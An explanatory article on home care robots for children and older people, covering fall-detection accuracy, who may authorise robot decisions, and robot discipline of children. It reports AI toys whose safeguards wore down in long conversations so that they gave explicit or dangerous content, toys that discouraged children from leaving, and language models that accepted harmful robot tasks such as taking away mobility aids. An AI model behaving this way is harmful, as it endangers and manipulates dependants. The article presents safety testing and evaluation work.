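# Robots that care for children and older people at home: what they may decide, who supervises them and how they are tested

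## What home robots do around children and older people, and which decisions are in question

A care robot is a robot that watches, assists, reminds or keeps company with a dependant at home. A dependant is a child, or an adult who relies on other people for daily care or safety. Engineers have worked on such robots for decades, and much of the current interest comes from a shortage of human carers. In the United States, 38.2 million people provide unpaid elder care, according to government figures in GOOD's *A dementia patient and his wife got their lives back*, and paid home care aides are hard to find because the wages are low and the work is heavy.

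A robot that looks after someone must choose many times a day whether to speak up, insist, stand in the way or fetch a human, while one that only washes dishes rarely has to overrule anybody. The robot "decides" in the sense that its software selects one action over another without a person approving the choice at that moment. How much these choices matter depends first on what the robot can do.

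### Four kinds of machine

Shops already sell talking toys and companions. Older talking toys played scripted lines, while newer ones pass a child's words to a chatbot, which writes a new reply each time. R.J. Cross of the American consumer group PIRG said in KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that these chatbots are meant for adults, so the toy maker has to add its own safeguards. PIRG tested seven of these toys for its 2026 toy-safety report. The GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which their makers market to children as young as three, at first gave replies suited to a child, but their replies later became sexually explicit. The Bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the Panda's after 30 to 40. The Panda also produced a ten-point list of places to find knives in a home, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas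 toys could put your kids at risk* (2026).

Adult researchers had to question the toys at length to get these answers, so the tests don't show how often children would hear them in ordinary play. It is still worrying that switching the Panda off and on did not restore its safeguards. The toy has a long-term memory, so an older sibling's conversation could carry over to a younger child. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their online listings for the toys that PIRG flagged. Some makers have improved their toys. For example, parents can now turn off the chatbot in the Miko 3 robot and keep its preloaded games and stories.

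Similar machines are also being developed for older people. Talker News' *Can a robot rabbit toy that uses AI help combat loneliness?* (2026) described an AI rabbit whose developers hope it will ease loneliness in old age as well as entertain children. A talking companion like this works without human help, and no adult checks its replies before a child hears them, so the machines with the least physical ability already run with very little supervision.

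Reminder and monitoring devices mostly stay in one place. They speak at a set hour, answer questions, or alert someone when a sensor detects something unusual. For many older adults, the nearest thing to a care robot, apart from a vacuum cleaner, is a speaker with a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, according to *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), an Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times. Some makers have built on the idea with swivelling tabletop machines such as ElliQ, a companion for older people. Once somebody has set the schedule, these devices can give reminders on their own, but they cannot bring a glass of water to take with a pill. Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, finds such devices too limited because a carer does far more than keep someone company.

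Mobile robots can fetch and carry. In May 2026 the Californian company Hello Robot launched the Stretch 4, a wheeled robot priced at nearly $30,000. Its telescoping gripper can retrieve a water bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw. In January 2026 LG showed CLOiD, a wheeled robot with two arms and five-fingered hands, but the company had announced no production plans when New Atlas published *LG’s housekeeper robot designed to automate your daily chores*. CLOiD uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text, to turn camera images into structured data about the room. A second model turns what the robot sees and hears into movements. China Mobile, a Chinese state telecoms company, has built a robot dog meant to accompany older people to the shops and carry their bags. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (Gong Wenjing, 2026), published in the overseas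 edition of the *People's Daily*, reports that the crowd around the stand at a trade fair in Wuzhen in November 2026 prevented the dog from demonstrating how it finds lost objects.

People usually picture general-purpose humanoids, but these are the robots furthest from use in ordinary homes. The best documented is NEO, from the company 1X. In April, 1X (2026) announced that its Californian factory had begun full-scale production, that the first customer shipments would follow in 2026, and that its first year's capacity of more than 10,000 robots had sold out in five days. Placing an order requires only a refundable $200 deposit, so these orders may not all become purchases. In October, 1X was still taking pre-orders, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* treated the delivery dates as company plans, not as evidence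 that many households had the robot.

NEO does only modest tasks on its own. On its *NEO* page, 1X promises early owners "basic autonomy" that will grow over time. Elsewhere 1X advertises that the robot works autonomously by default, and it labels two demonstrations as autonomous, one of NEO walking to a person and one of it putting away dishes. For chores NEO has not learned, the owner can book a remote operator, a person who watches or steers the robot from elsewhere. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in one early press trial, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement, and NEO still took over a minute to fetch a bottle from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. 1X will block cooking at first. Its rival Figure reports that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, but those trials involved towels, beds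 and living rooms, not caring for people.

### What makers say about babysitting and elder care

Tesla does not yet sell a home robot, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted at Davos in January 2026 that everyone on Earth would want a humanoid. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he asked who would not want one to watch over their children, "assuming it's very safe". He said that care for elderly parents is expensive, that there are too few young people to provide it, and that a robot able to look after and protect an elderly parent would be "an amazing thing to have". Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, was then doing simple tasks in the company's own factory. Musk thought that public sales would begin by the end of 2027, once Tesla was confident of the robot's reliability, safety and range of functions.

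That prediction depends mostly on the condition that the robot is safe. A robot can have soft limbs and good balance and still be unsafe to leave with a toddler, because it answers a question badly or fails to notice that the child has stopped making noise. In TechRadar's *It’s an awesome robot. It looks like a human*, technology columnist Lance Ulanoff accepted Musk's account of the care shortage but expected years of testing before anyone could safely leave a robot "home alone with grandma". A robot left home alone with a dependant has sole charge, meaning that it is the only carer present and no responsible human is in the home.

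Companies closer to delivering a product tend to promise less. 1X sells NEO mainly on chores such as laundry and dishes, and LG speaks of a home without housework. According to Gong, the Chinese industry expects that within three to five years the first robots in ordinary homes will patrol the house, fetch objects, do simple tidying or give older people non-medical help. These tasks do not include minding children. Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics centre in Shenzhen, argued in the same report that robots caring for older people or keeping children company should strengthen what human carers can do and not replace the bond between people.

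There is some evidence that robots benefit older people. A 2025 review in *Geriatric Nursing*, summarised by Market Business News, covered 41 studies of robots that gave emotional support or helped with communication, physical tasks or health management. It reported improvements in depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety. These findings make a reasonable case for using robots as helpers, but not for leaving them in sole charge of an older person.

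### One home in New Hampshire

The Associated Press story describes a care robot used by Brian Marquis and his wife Brenda, both 59. Brian has dementia and has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Brenda looks after him and uses a motorised wheelchair. The couple could not recruit enough home care. After their second service dog died, Brenda wrote to Begum at the nearby university to ask about robotic dogs, and ended up with a Stretch 4, which the couple call Robbie. Begum's laboratory runs it as a pilot with money from the National Institute on Aging.

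The robot Robbie spends much of the day at a charging station and rolls out several times to prompt Brian. It asks whether he wants to exercise now, tells him to answer yes or no, and if he says yes, plays a video on its screen for him to follow. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water, and reminds him about his medicine and evening routine. It prompts him to wash only after he has entered the bathroom. Robbie times these prompts using its own cameras and other sensors in the home, which together show where the robot is and who is in the room.

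The programme for all this hangs on the couple's wall. People chose its prompts in advance, and Robbie decides little itself. It has to recognise a person, a place and an answer. Brian is pleased with the robot. He told the reporter that he cannot remember to wash, and that the robot "just really kind of set me free almost".

Brenda still runs the household and provides the care that prompts cannot. She used to order groceries online because she was afraid to be away from Brian for long, but now she shops in person or goes to a mahjong game. She says the robot is "gonna take care of him".

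During those hours Robbie appears to have sole charge of a man with dementia, although its designers describe a smaller role. GOOD quoted Sajay Arthanat, a professor of occupational therapy on the project, as saying that the aim was to complement a human carer's work, not replace the carer. This difference creates a risk of overtrust, which means relying on a robot for more than it can do. Whether Brenda's reliance is overtrust depends on what Brian might need while she is out. Robbie can remind him to drink, but the Los Angeles Times version mentions no way for it to summon help if he falls. That version also describes what happens if he says yes to the exercise question, but not what happens if he says no. This is one couple's account to a journalist, so it can't show how often such an arrangement goes wrong.

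### From informing to restraining

Robbie informs and reminds. A more capable robot could do much more to change what a person does. The table lists six steps that cover most of the possibilities and applies each to two invented cases in which someone wants to go outside and may get hurt.

| Step | A girl of six wants to ride her scooter in the road | A man of 82 wants to walk to the shop on an icy evening |
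|---|---|---|
| Inform: state a fact | The robot tells her that cars use the road | It tells him that the pavement is icy |
| Remind: bring back a rule or plan the person already knows | It repeats her parents' rule that she rides in the garden | It mentions that he meant to take his stick after dark |
| Persuade: try to change the person's mind | It proposes a race around the garden | It suggests that he wait until morning |
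| Withhold: keep back an object or a service | It does not bring the scooter from the shed | It does not bring the shoes he asks for |
| Restrain: limit movement by holding, blocking or locking | It stands in the gateway or holds her arm | It locks the front door |
| Report: tell someone else | It sends a message to her father | It sends a message to his daughter |

The boundaries are rough. A reminder repeated ten times in an hour is pressure, and a robot that mentions only the facts against going out is persuading. Some toys already on sale also use persuasion, and not always for the child's good. Danny Katz of PIRG's Colorado branch said in Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* that some AI toys try to keep a child playing when the child wants to leave.

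None of the makers above advertises a robot that physically restrains people, but a lack of strength wouldn't rule it out. According to its specifications, NEO can carry 55 pounds, about the weight of an eight-year-old.

Discipline can occur at any of the steps. It is any act meant to correct a child's behaviour, from a reminder of a rule to a penalty or physical restraint. The robot is protecting the child if it keeps her scooter in the shed because the road is busy. Keeping it there until tomorrow because she rode in the road today is a penalty, which the robot may impose only if someone has given it that right.

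Reporting involves no physical force, even though it comes last in the table, and it can accompany any of the other steps. But it tells someone else about a person's private life, and nobody can take the message back. A report that hands a decision or an alert to a human is an escalation. Because the human may not answer, the robot also needs a safe state, which is what it does when it cannot decide or cannot reach anyone. Its designers choose this state in advance as the option that should do the least harm.

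### Who has authority over whom

The two columns of the table describe nearly the same acts, but different people are entitled to order them. A child has a guardian, the human responsible for a dependant, who may be a parent, a relative or an appointed carer. The girl's father may forbid the road, put the scooter away and hold her by the arm, and he may ask a babysitter to do the same within limits. A robot in that house would act on authority delegated to it. People disagree about how much authority a parent can delegate to a machine, and a parent's own authority shrinks as the child grows up.

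The 82-year-old man has not given anyone authority to decide for him. Law and medicine usually presume that an adult can make his own decisions, including unwise ones, until someone has good grounds to conclude that he cannot. The test is decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it is made. An adult who has capacity may have carers, but he has no guardian. The man's daughter can tell him she is worried about the ice, but if she has the robot lock the door, she is confining him, even though she paid for the robot.

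At Davos, Musk grouped care for children with care for older people because he was addressing the same customer, a working-age person with both children and elderly parents. That customer has authority over the children but usually has none over the parents.

Brian Marquis, an adult with dementia, falls somewhere between. His diagnosis does not by itself show which decisions he can make. He may be able to refuse an exercise video but unable, on the same day, to weigh what happens if he skips a medicine. A robot that accepts only yes or no would receive the same "no" in both cases.

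## How a robot judges what is happening in a home, and where it goes wrong

A care robot's software has to work out what is happening before the robot can remind, persuade or report. It usually does this in four steps. Sensors record images, sound, heat or movement. A detection program picks out a moment that may matter, such as a thud, a cry or a small child close to the stove. A model then interprets the moment, perhaps as "a toddler is reaching for a pan". Finally, a rule or another model selects a response, such as speaking to the child or sending her mother a message.

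Each step uses only the output of the step before it. If a chair blocks the camera's view of the stove, the detection program can't detect anything there. If the model mistakes a doll on the kitchen floor for an injured child, the rule will work as designed and the robot will call the mother home from work.

### One fall monitor, step by step

Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, measured such a chain of steps in one occupied room. They used a fixed monitor, not a robot, but a robot could use the same steps. Both work for Senecta, the company developing the monitor, and they staged the falls themselves.

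A thermal camera and a microphone record continuously. The camera produces a grid of 160 by 120 heat readings, which shows a warm body and its posture but not a face. The detection program cuts a clip when sound and movement both rise well above the room's usual level within two seconds, or when the movement alone is large. The clip normally runs from 3 seconds before that moment to 15 seconds after it.

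The clip goes to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that Senecta had not trained for the task. The model fills in a short form with whether the person fell (yes or no), where they ended up, and a reason. A fixed rule changes a yes to a no if the person landed on furniture, because sitting down heavily is not a fall. If the answer is still yes, the device asks aloud, "Are you okay?"

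During 76 hours of ordinary life, the model reviewed 395 clips and reported no falls, so it raised no false alarms. But it detected only four of the nine staged falls that the camera could see. Much of this problem came from an instruction to treat a person who drops out of view as not having fallen. Senecta had added the instruction for a camera that stood low behind a bed. With the camera in another position, people fell at the edge of the picture, and the model followed the instruction literally and did not report those falls.

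The model missed 20 of the 24 staged falls, 15 of which ended out of sight. In 16 of the 20, its explanation described someone collapsing or losing balance, so it had interpreted the scene correctly but gave the wrong answer because it followed an instruction. When Junca and Junca removed that instruction, the model caught all nine visible falls and 13 of the 15 hidden ones, and raised no false alarms in a sample of 73 ordinary clips. However, it reported a fall both times that somebody lay down on the floor on purpose.

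Mistakes earlier in the chain were harder to correct. Junca and Junca also ran the model on laboratory recordings from a coarser sensor, where it detected 69% of falls. When they reduced the picture to 8 by 6 readings, the size that the cheapest sensors produce, the model detected 34%. At that size, a person near the bottom of the picture became a few warm blocks and looked like someone leaving the room.

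The detection program does not react to a slow, quiet collapse in a room that is already busy, so the model never receives footage of the fall. A later clip is unlikely to help. The model reported no fall in any of the 22 clips that began with a person already on the floor, because it was instructed to check whether an upright person had collapsed. Answers took more than 21 seconds for half of the home clips and more than 74 seconds for a tenth of them. For part of the study, the online service took minutes to answer or did not answer.

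*From Companion to Guardian* (2026), a paper on a robot dog for older adults, describes a response rule that needs far less evidence. A single cue, such as closed eyes, a lying posture or a rapid drop, starts a 60-second safety check. Unless the person says "okay" or presses a button, the robot goes into emergency mode. Someone dozing in an armchair could sleep through the check, and the robot would declare a false emergency even though it had correctly observed that their eyes were closed. The paper suggests that the robot could consider the time of day and whether the person is on a bed or sofa, and repeat its question before treating silence as an emergency.

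### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an older woman falls once in 100 days. Each day, her fall detector also picks up 1,000 harmless movements that resemble falls, such as sitting down quickly or bending to a low cupboard. It catches 95% of real falls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless movements. Over 100 days, it flags 100 of the 100,000 harmless movements, or one a day, and an average of 0.95 real falls. Only about 1 alarm in 106 is therefore real.

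The numbers are invented, but the effect is general. Harmless movements outnumber falls by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Catching every fall would barely help, because only 1 alarm in 101 would be real. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise that share to about 1 in 12. The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate, or how often the person falls. If the woman fell every day, about half of the same detector's alarms would be real.

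Laboratory tests hide this problem because they contain many falls and little ordinary activity. *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar* reports a radar detector that caught 13 of 14 recorded falls without a false alarm, and then raised none in a live test with 20 harmless activities. Twenty activities are too few to show that false alarms would be rare enough in a home, because a detector that wrongly flagged 14% of harmless movements would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of raising none in that test. The people in such tests also differ from the people who need the device. According to *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, developers validated most wearable detectors on healthy volunteers who pretended to fall.

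Junca and Junca's study shows that a fall detector can do well in the laboratory and still raise many false alarms in a home. They built two conventional detectors from the laboratory recordings, a trained classifier and a simple rule that looks for a rapid drop. When tested on laboratory recordings of other people, the classifier caught every fall and the rule caught 94%, and each wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless clips. In the occupied room, the classifier raised 14.2 false alarms a day and the rule 23.9. In an earlier comparison that Junca and Junca cite, 13 published detectors that use motion sensors caught an average of 57% of 29 real falls and raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day.

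Real falls are harder to collect, and the most detailed recent count comes from a care facility in Japan, not from private homes. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, monitored seven residents with Parkinson's disease or related conditions, using a ceiling-mounted depth camera. Two researchers reviewed the video and counted 74 falls in 6,272 hours. The system caught 39 of them, and 45% of its alerts were for real falls. Staff had recorded only 21 of the 74, so the system caught at least 18 that they had not. An updated version caught 23 of 34 falls, but among different residents, so the update may not explain the improvement.

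The 45% looks far better than 1 in 106 mostly because these residents fell so often, about once in every three and a half days of recording. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a test by Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues of a wearable sensor that works with radio beacons around the home. In people with the disease, it caught 92% of falls with 0.65 false alarms a day. The 92% is uncertain because the recordings contained only 270 seconds of falling in more than two million seconds of data.

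The last column of the table applies each system's results to the woman who falls once in 100 days.

| System | Falls tested | Falls caught | False alarms a day | Share of her alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | None | 95% | 1 | 1 in 106 |
| Depth camera (Kamo and colleagues) | Real, in a care facility | 53% | 0.18 | About 1 in 35 |
| Wearable sensor (Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues) | Real, mostly at home | 92% | 0.65 | About 1 in 72 |
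| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Junca and Junca) | Staged, in an occupied room | 4 of 9 | None in 76 hours; the true rate could be up to 1.2 | Unknown; about 1 in 270 at the upper limit |
| Trained classifier (Junca and Junca) | Staged, in an occupied room | 6 of 9 | 14.2 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Rapid-drop rule (Junca and Junca) | Staged, in an occupied room | 7 of 9 | 23.9 | About 1 in 3,100 |

None of these systems has been shown, on evidence strong enough to justify relying on it alone, to catch nearly every fall while raising few false alarms in ordinary life. A false alarm that only makes a device ask "Are you okay?" is much less disruptive than one that wakes a daughter at three in the morning, so how certain a robot must be before it calls a human is a separate choice from how certain it must be before it asks. But minor interruptions also matter if they are frequent. Junca and Junca expect that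 a household will switch off a device that interrupts it twice a day.

### What the sensors leave out

Sensors never pick up some of the facts that determine the right response, such as a person's intention, so better detection would not solve everything. In Junca and Junca's laboratory recordings, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 135 falls, not counting falls from a bed, and described 87 of these as deliberate movements such as crouching or kneeling. The performers had stood up again within seconds, and a fall followed by a quick recovery looks much like a crouch. A person watching the same blurred picture might have made the same mistake.

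Robots also have difficulty telling play from fighting. When two brothers wrestle on the carpet and the younger one is underneath, shrieking, a camera and a microphone could record nearly the same thing in either case. Their mother knows that they do this every evening and that the younger boy shouts a particular word when he wants to stop. A robot that separates them every evening spoils their game, but one that learns to ignore the shrieking may one day ignore a child who is hurt.

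In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz describe a robot and a child playing a clapping game that gets faster until the child makes a mistake and pushes the robot. The parent angrily yanks the child away. The robot detects that the child is distressed, shows a game on its chest screen, and invites the child to sit in its warm lap.

The robot has judged the child's feelings correctly, but its response may still be a poor one. The parent may have been about to comfort the child, or may have wanted the child to think about the push. The robot competes with the parent when it offers a game and a lap. Arnold and Scheutz propose testing how a robot can help a child reconnect with the other people in the room, as well as how it can distract a child.

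Family history also affects what an action means. A father who grabs his daughter's arm beside a road may be preventing an accident, while in another family the same movement may be part of a long pattern of violence. A robot cannot tell which from a ten-second clip. It can also miss recent agreements. The man of 82 who puts on his coat on an icy evening may have arranged the day before for a neighbour to walk with him. If the robot was charging in another room when they spoke, it can detect only that an old man is about to go out in icy weather.

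A new babysitter also lacks most of this knowledge, and parents still leave her with their children. But they brief her first, she asks questions, and she has years of experience with other families. A family could brief a robot too, and the robot could store what it was told more reliably than a babysitter remembers it, so better design could solve part of the problem.

Somebody has to keep the robot's notes up to date, and the robot has to know whose word to accept. If a six-year-old says her father has allowed her to ride in the road, the robot needs a way to check with him. Recording everything would fill some gaps in the robot's knowledge, but it would also create a permanent record of the family's private life.

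### Robots that language models control

Some developers hope that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can supply the common sense that sensors and fixed rules lack. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, which the *International Journal of Social Robotics* published in 2025. They used only text prompts, with no physical robot.

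One set of tests examined whether a robot's behaviour changed when a person was described as having a different gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age. The researchers gave a model an unfinished sentence, such as one about how far a robot should stand from the person, and a list of possible endings. They measured the probability the model assigned to each ending, since some robots choose their actions this way. Other prompts concerned the robot's facial expression, how much to trust someone in shared work, how clean a person's room would be, whom to rescue first, who was a security risk, and whom to ask for help with a chore.

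Researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the smaller Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 chose a sad face for the robot to show blind and paralysed people. It also assigned both groups low trust, and it predicted that the rooms of children and teenagers would be dirty. When choosing between a person with a disability and a person without one to cook dinner, it nearly always chose the person without, whatever the other person's disability was. Mistral chose a sad face for an "old" or "elderly" person but not for an "older adult", so wording alone could change how the robot would greet the same person.

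The researchers deliberately put personal details into every prompt, even where they were irrelevant, so the results don't show how often a well-designed robot would behave like this. A developer can leave some of these details out, but a care robot often needs to be given the information that someone is 85 or cannot see, and this could lead it to underestimate what that person can do for herself.

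In another set of tests, researchers checked whether models would accept harmful instructions. They told four chatbots, in the versions available in December 2023, that they were controlling a robot with arms, and asked them to rate a list of tasks, 31 of which were harmful. Llama 2, running in HuggingChat, rated 10 of the harmful tasks acceptable, compared with 8 for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, 3 for Google's Gemini and 1 for Microsoft's Copilot.

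The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, walking frames or canes, without permission. This is probably the study's most important result for care robots. Moving a walking frame into the corner looks like tidying up, but it confines an owner who cannot walk without it. The researchers say that a robot should take a mobility aid away only with the person's permission, which is another thing that a picture of the room does not show.

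The models also reacted to labels more than to descriptions. All four rejected a task called "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. About a fifth of the decisions were wrong when the researchers asked only how difficult the tasks were, compared with about an eighth when they also asked whether each task was acceptable. This suggests that developers should build in a separate check on whether an action is acceptable, although asking about acceptability did not prevent the failures with mobility aids.

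Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it fails once, as an engineer would ground an aircraft after one critical part failed in early tests. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* quotes Azeem as saying that an AI system directing a robot around vulnerable people should meet standards at least as strict as those for a new medical device or drug. The strict criterion makes sense for a robot in sole charge, but it doesn't measure how often a model would fail, and the researchers ran each task only once under each form of the question.

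These chatbots are now almost three years old, so their scores should not be applied to current models. Even in 2023, Copilot, which used the more advanced GPT-4, accepted far fewer harmful tasks than ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and newer models may well refuse more. Researchers have also written harder tests. One of them, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), uses 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, based on the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

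However, a robot's model may refuse an unsafe request in conversation but comply with it when controlling the robot. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes this problem and proposes a safety check that runs while the robot is acting.

A newer model can be worse at interpreting a scene. Junca and Junca gave the same laboratory clips and instructions to three versions of Gemini Flash. The oldest, 3.5, caught 86% of the falls, version 3.7 caught 80%, and version 3.8 caught 69%. None of them flagged a harmless clip. A maker that updates a robot's model without repeating the tests could therefore make the robot worse at detecting falls. The same version can also give different answers about the same clip. When Junca and Junca sent 1,001 laboratory clips to version 3.8 twice, it changed its answer on 41 of them.

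### What testers found in talking toys

AI toys already use language models to answer children, and their software has to judge whether each answer suits the child who asked. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group's research arm, published its first tests of these toys in November 2025, in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the testers chose four toys sold for children between 3 and 12: a teddy bear called Kumma, a stuffed rocket called Grok, the Miko 3 robot and a small plastic robot called Robot MINI. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* reports that they could test only three, because Robot MINI would not stay connected to the internet.

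Kumma, from the Singapore company FoloToy, did worst. The National (2025) reported that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual subjects in conversations of more than ten minutes. One toy brought up sexual ideas that the testers had not mentioned, according to a passage from the PIRG report that FlowingData (2025) reproduced. Two of the toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. PIRG found that the makers had added safeguards, but that they varied in quality and sometimes failed completely.

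OpenAI soon told reporters that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma bear, ran an internal safety audit and changed the toy. Kumma was back on sale by December. PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, as *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports.

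A maker can therefore correct particular answers within weeks once an outside tester has found them, but the toy may be no better at judging unfamiliar questions. Similar problems also kept appearing in other products. In the same month, PIRG published further research that found several toys giving inappropriate, dangerous or explicit information, according to NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. In PIRG's later tests, the safeguards of the toy rabbit and panda weakened only after a long conversation.

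That delay matters for any care robot that talks. A tester who asks a toy ten questions in five minutes may miss a fault that appears only after a child has talked to it all afternoon. As the conversation grows, the model has more text to respond to, and the child's age or the maker's instruction to be careful may have less influence on the next reply.

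## Whether a robot should discipline a child

A robot that misunderstands a situation does more harm if it then corrects someone because of that mistake. Suppose that Ben, who is seven, and his sister Ada, who is four, are fighting over a toy fire engine while their father is upstairs changing the baby. A care robot detects screaming, comes into the room and sees Ben wrench the engine out of Ada's hands. The engine belongs to Ben, but at breakfast their father told Ada she could play with it until lunch. It is now past twelve and nobody has eaten, so the children disagree about whether her turn is over. The robot was charging in another room during breakfast and did not hear what their father said.

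The father can be downstairs within a minute, so the robot does not have sole charge and can always call him instead of dealing with the quarrel itself. The forms of discipline, from a reminder to physical restraint, differ in how much the robot has to know before using them and how easily the father can correct a mistake.

### Repeating a parent's rule

The robot could say, "We don't snatch in this house." To say this, it has to know that the father made that rule, that the rule covers this case, and which child it is talking to. If it gets any of this wrong, it tells Ben off unfairly, and Ada may learn that the robot will take her side if she screams. Their father can correct this with both children by explaining what he said at breakfast.

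Reminders are also the form of discipline that researchers have tried most directly in real homes. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) planned reminders with each of ten families, then left a wheeled robot with eight of the families for about four days. Most reminders were for the children, about things like screen time, brushing teeth and bedtime. The robot drove to where an activity usually happened and took a photograph. If a simple detection program found a relevant person or object, a vision-language model checked whether the scene matched the family's description. The robot spoke only if the scene matched.

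One family asked the robot to suggest that the two children work separately whenever it found them doing homework together. The mother said that one evening they were sitting side by side, grumpy and arguing, when the robot came over and asked why they didn't consider separating. She thought the timing was very accurate. The robot could make the suggestion without working out who had started the argument, because the parents had already decided what it should suggest.

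The best argument for letting a robot discipline a child is that it can apply a parent's rules consistently. A tired parent may ignore snatching on Monday and shout about it on Tuesday, while a robot can repeat the rule in the same tone every time. If the robot only passes on what a parent has decided, the authority remains with the parent. Seven of the eight families liked having the robot do some of the reminding, and five felt that the children took reminders better from it. One mother said that her own repeated requests turned into nagging. Another valued that the robot did not lose its temper.

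Four days is too short to tell whether this would last, as several of the families said. The robot gave only 77 reminders across all eight homes, 28 of them because somebody had checked its screen, and the interviews contain more from parents than from children. The robot also made mistakes, such as giving a daughter a reminder meant for her mother and reminding a boy about screen time while he and a friend were reading a book. The boy thought this was funny, but Ben probably wouldn't, because his sister would be listening to the robot blame him.

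Consistency also has drawbacks. During the study one girl fell ill, which changed her mornings and bedtimes, and another family moved dinner out to the patio. A parent drops a rule on such days without thinking about it. A robot with no information about the illness will keep sending a sick child to brush her teeth at the usual time.

### Praise and persuasion

If Ada lets go of the engine, the robot could praise her for sharing, but it would have to know why she let go. She may have been generous or bored, or Ben may have twisted her finger, in which case the robot would be praising her for giving in to force. A parent who comes down later has no reason to look into a quarrel that seems to have ended well, so this kind of mistake can go unnoticed.

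*Robotic Nudges*, by Borenstein and Arkin, examines robots that nudge people, a term from Thaler and Sunstein for steering someone's behaviour while leaving the choice open. A robot can nudge positively, such as with rewards and encouragement, or negatively, such as with disappointed words or by crossing its arms and tilting its head. Borenstein and Arkin note that a parent may sometimes offer a child a reward for behaving better, but most people would object if a stranger did so. They conclude that a robot's permission to nudge should depend partly on how familiar it is with the person.

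But the robot needs permission from Ben's father to reward him, however long it has been in the house. Even a neighbour who has known Ben since he was born shouldn't promise him sweets for obeying her unless his parents are happy with that.

Borenstein and Arkin raise two objections to nudging. The first is that it manipulates rational people and so fails to respect them. This objection is weaker for a four-year-old than for an adult, since parents distract and coax small children all day, but it grows stronger every year as the child becomes better able to decide for herself. The second is that somebody will misuse the technique. A child is more vulnerable to this than an adult because she is less likely to notice. For example, the maker of a robot that coaxes Ada into sharing could also program it to coax her into asking for another toy.

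They also note that a designer controls a robot's behaviour more precisely than one person can control another's, and that an owner might choose which nudges to allow. This partly addresses the worry about misuse, but only if the owner can find out what the nudges are. A father can read a list of sentences the robot can say and delete the ones he dislikes, but he would find it much harder to review the angle of its head.

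Choosing a robot's goal is harder than choosing its method. In one paper's example, a robot taps a working parent to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for a long time. The parent might be startled, according to the paper, or offended at the suggestion of being a bad parent. The robot is applying somebody's view of how much attention a child needs, and the family may not share that view.

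To persuade Ben and Ada to take turns, the robot would need to know what each child wants and what a fair division would be. If it pushes for whatever ends the noise soonest, it will tend to press the child who gives way more easily, and that child will lose most of the quarrels. One experiment suggests a way to help without settling who is right. Shen, Slovak and Jung (2018), in *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening*, had 32 pairs of children aged three to six play for 50 minutes with a small robot that told them when to change activities. For some pairs, the robot also signalled, whenever it could, that a conflict over an object had started, and offered prompts for resolving it. It stayed out of the other pairs' conflicts.

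The children whose robot intervened were more likely to settle their conflicts constructively. Shen and colleagues concluded that a robot mediator's key job was to flag the start of a conflict. A robot can say "You both want the fire engine" without knowing what happened earlier, because the sentence is true whichever child is in the right. But it has to say it before one child pulls the toy away. The session was also too short to tell whether children would still listen after a month of such prompts. According to Labroots (2018), Shen and colleagues also thought that children from poorer households might need a different approach because they tend to have had less formal teaching in resolving conflicts.

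### Taking away a toy or sending a child out

The robot could put the fire engine on a high shelf until the father comes down, which takes it from both children for a minute without blaming either of them. If it keeps the engine from Ben until tomorrow because he snatched, it is imposing a penalty, and it needs to know far more: what Ben did, whether he knew the rule, whether he had an excuse and how severe a penalty his father would think fair. Going by the camera recording, Ben would lose his own birthday present for taking it back when he believed his sister's turn was over.

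Critics say such robots do not understand motive, and the footage won't show whether Ben grabbed the engine because he thought it was his turn or because he enjoys making Ada cry. A robot with a language model could ask, as a babysitter would. It would then have two conflicting accounts, one of them from a four-year-old, and no memory of breakfast to check them against. The main difference between the robot and the father in this case is that the father knows what he promised. Little is lost by delaying a penalty, so the robot can leave it to him.

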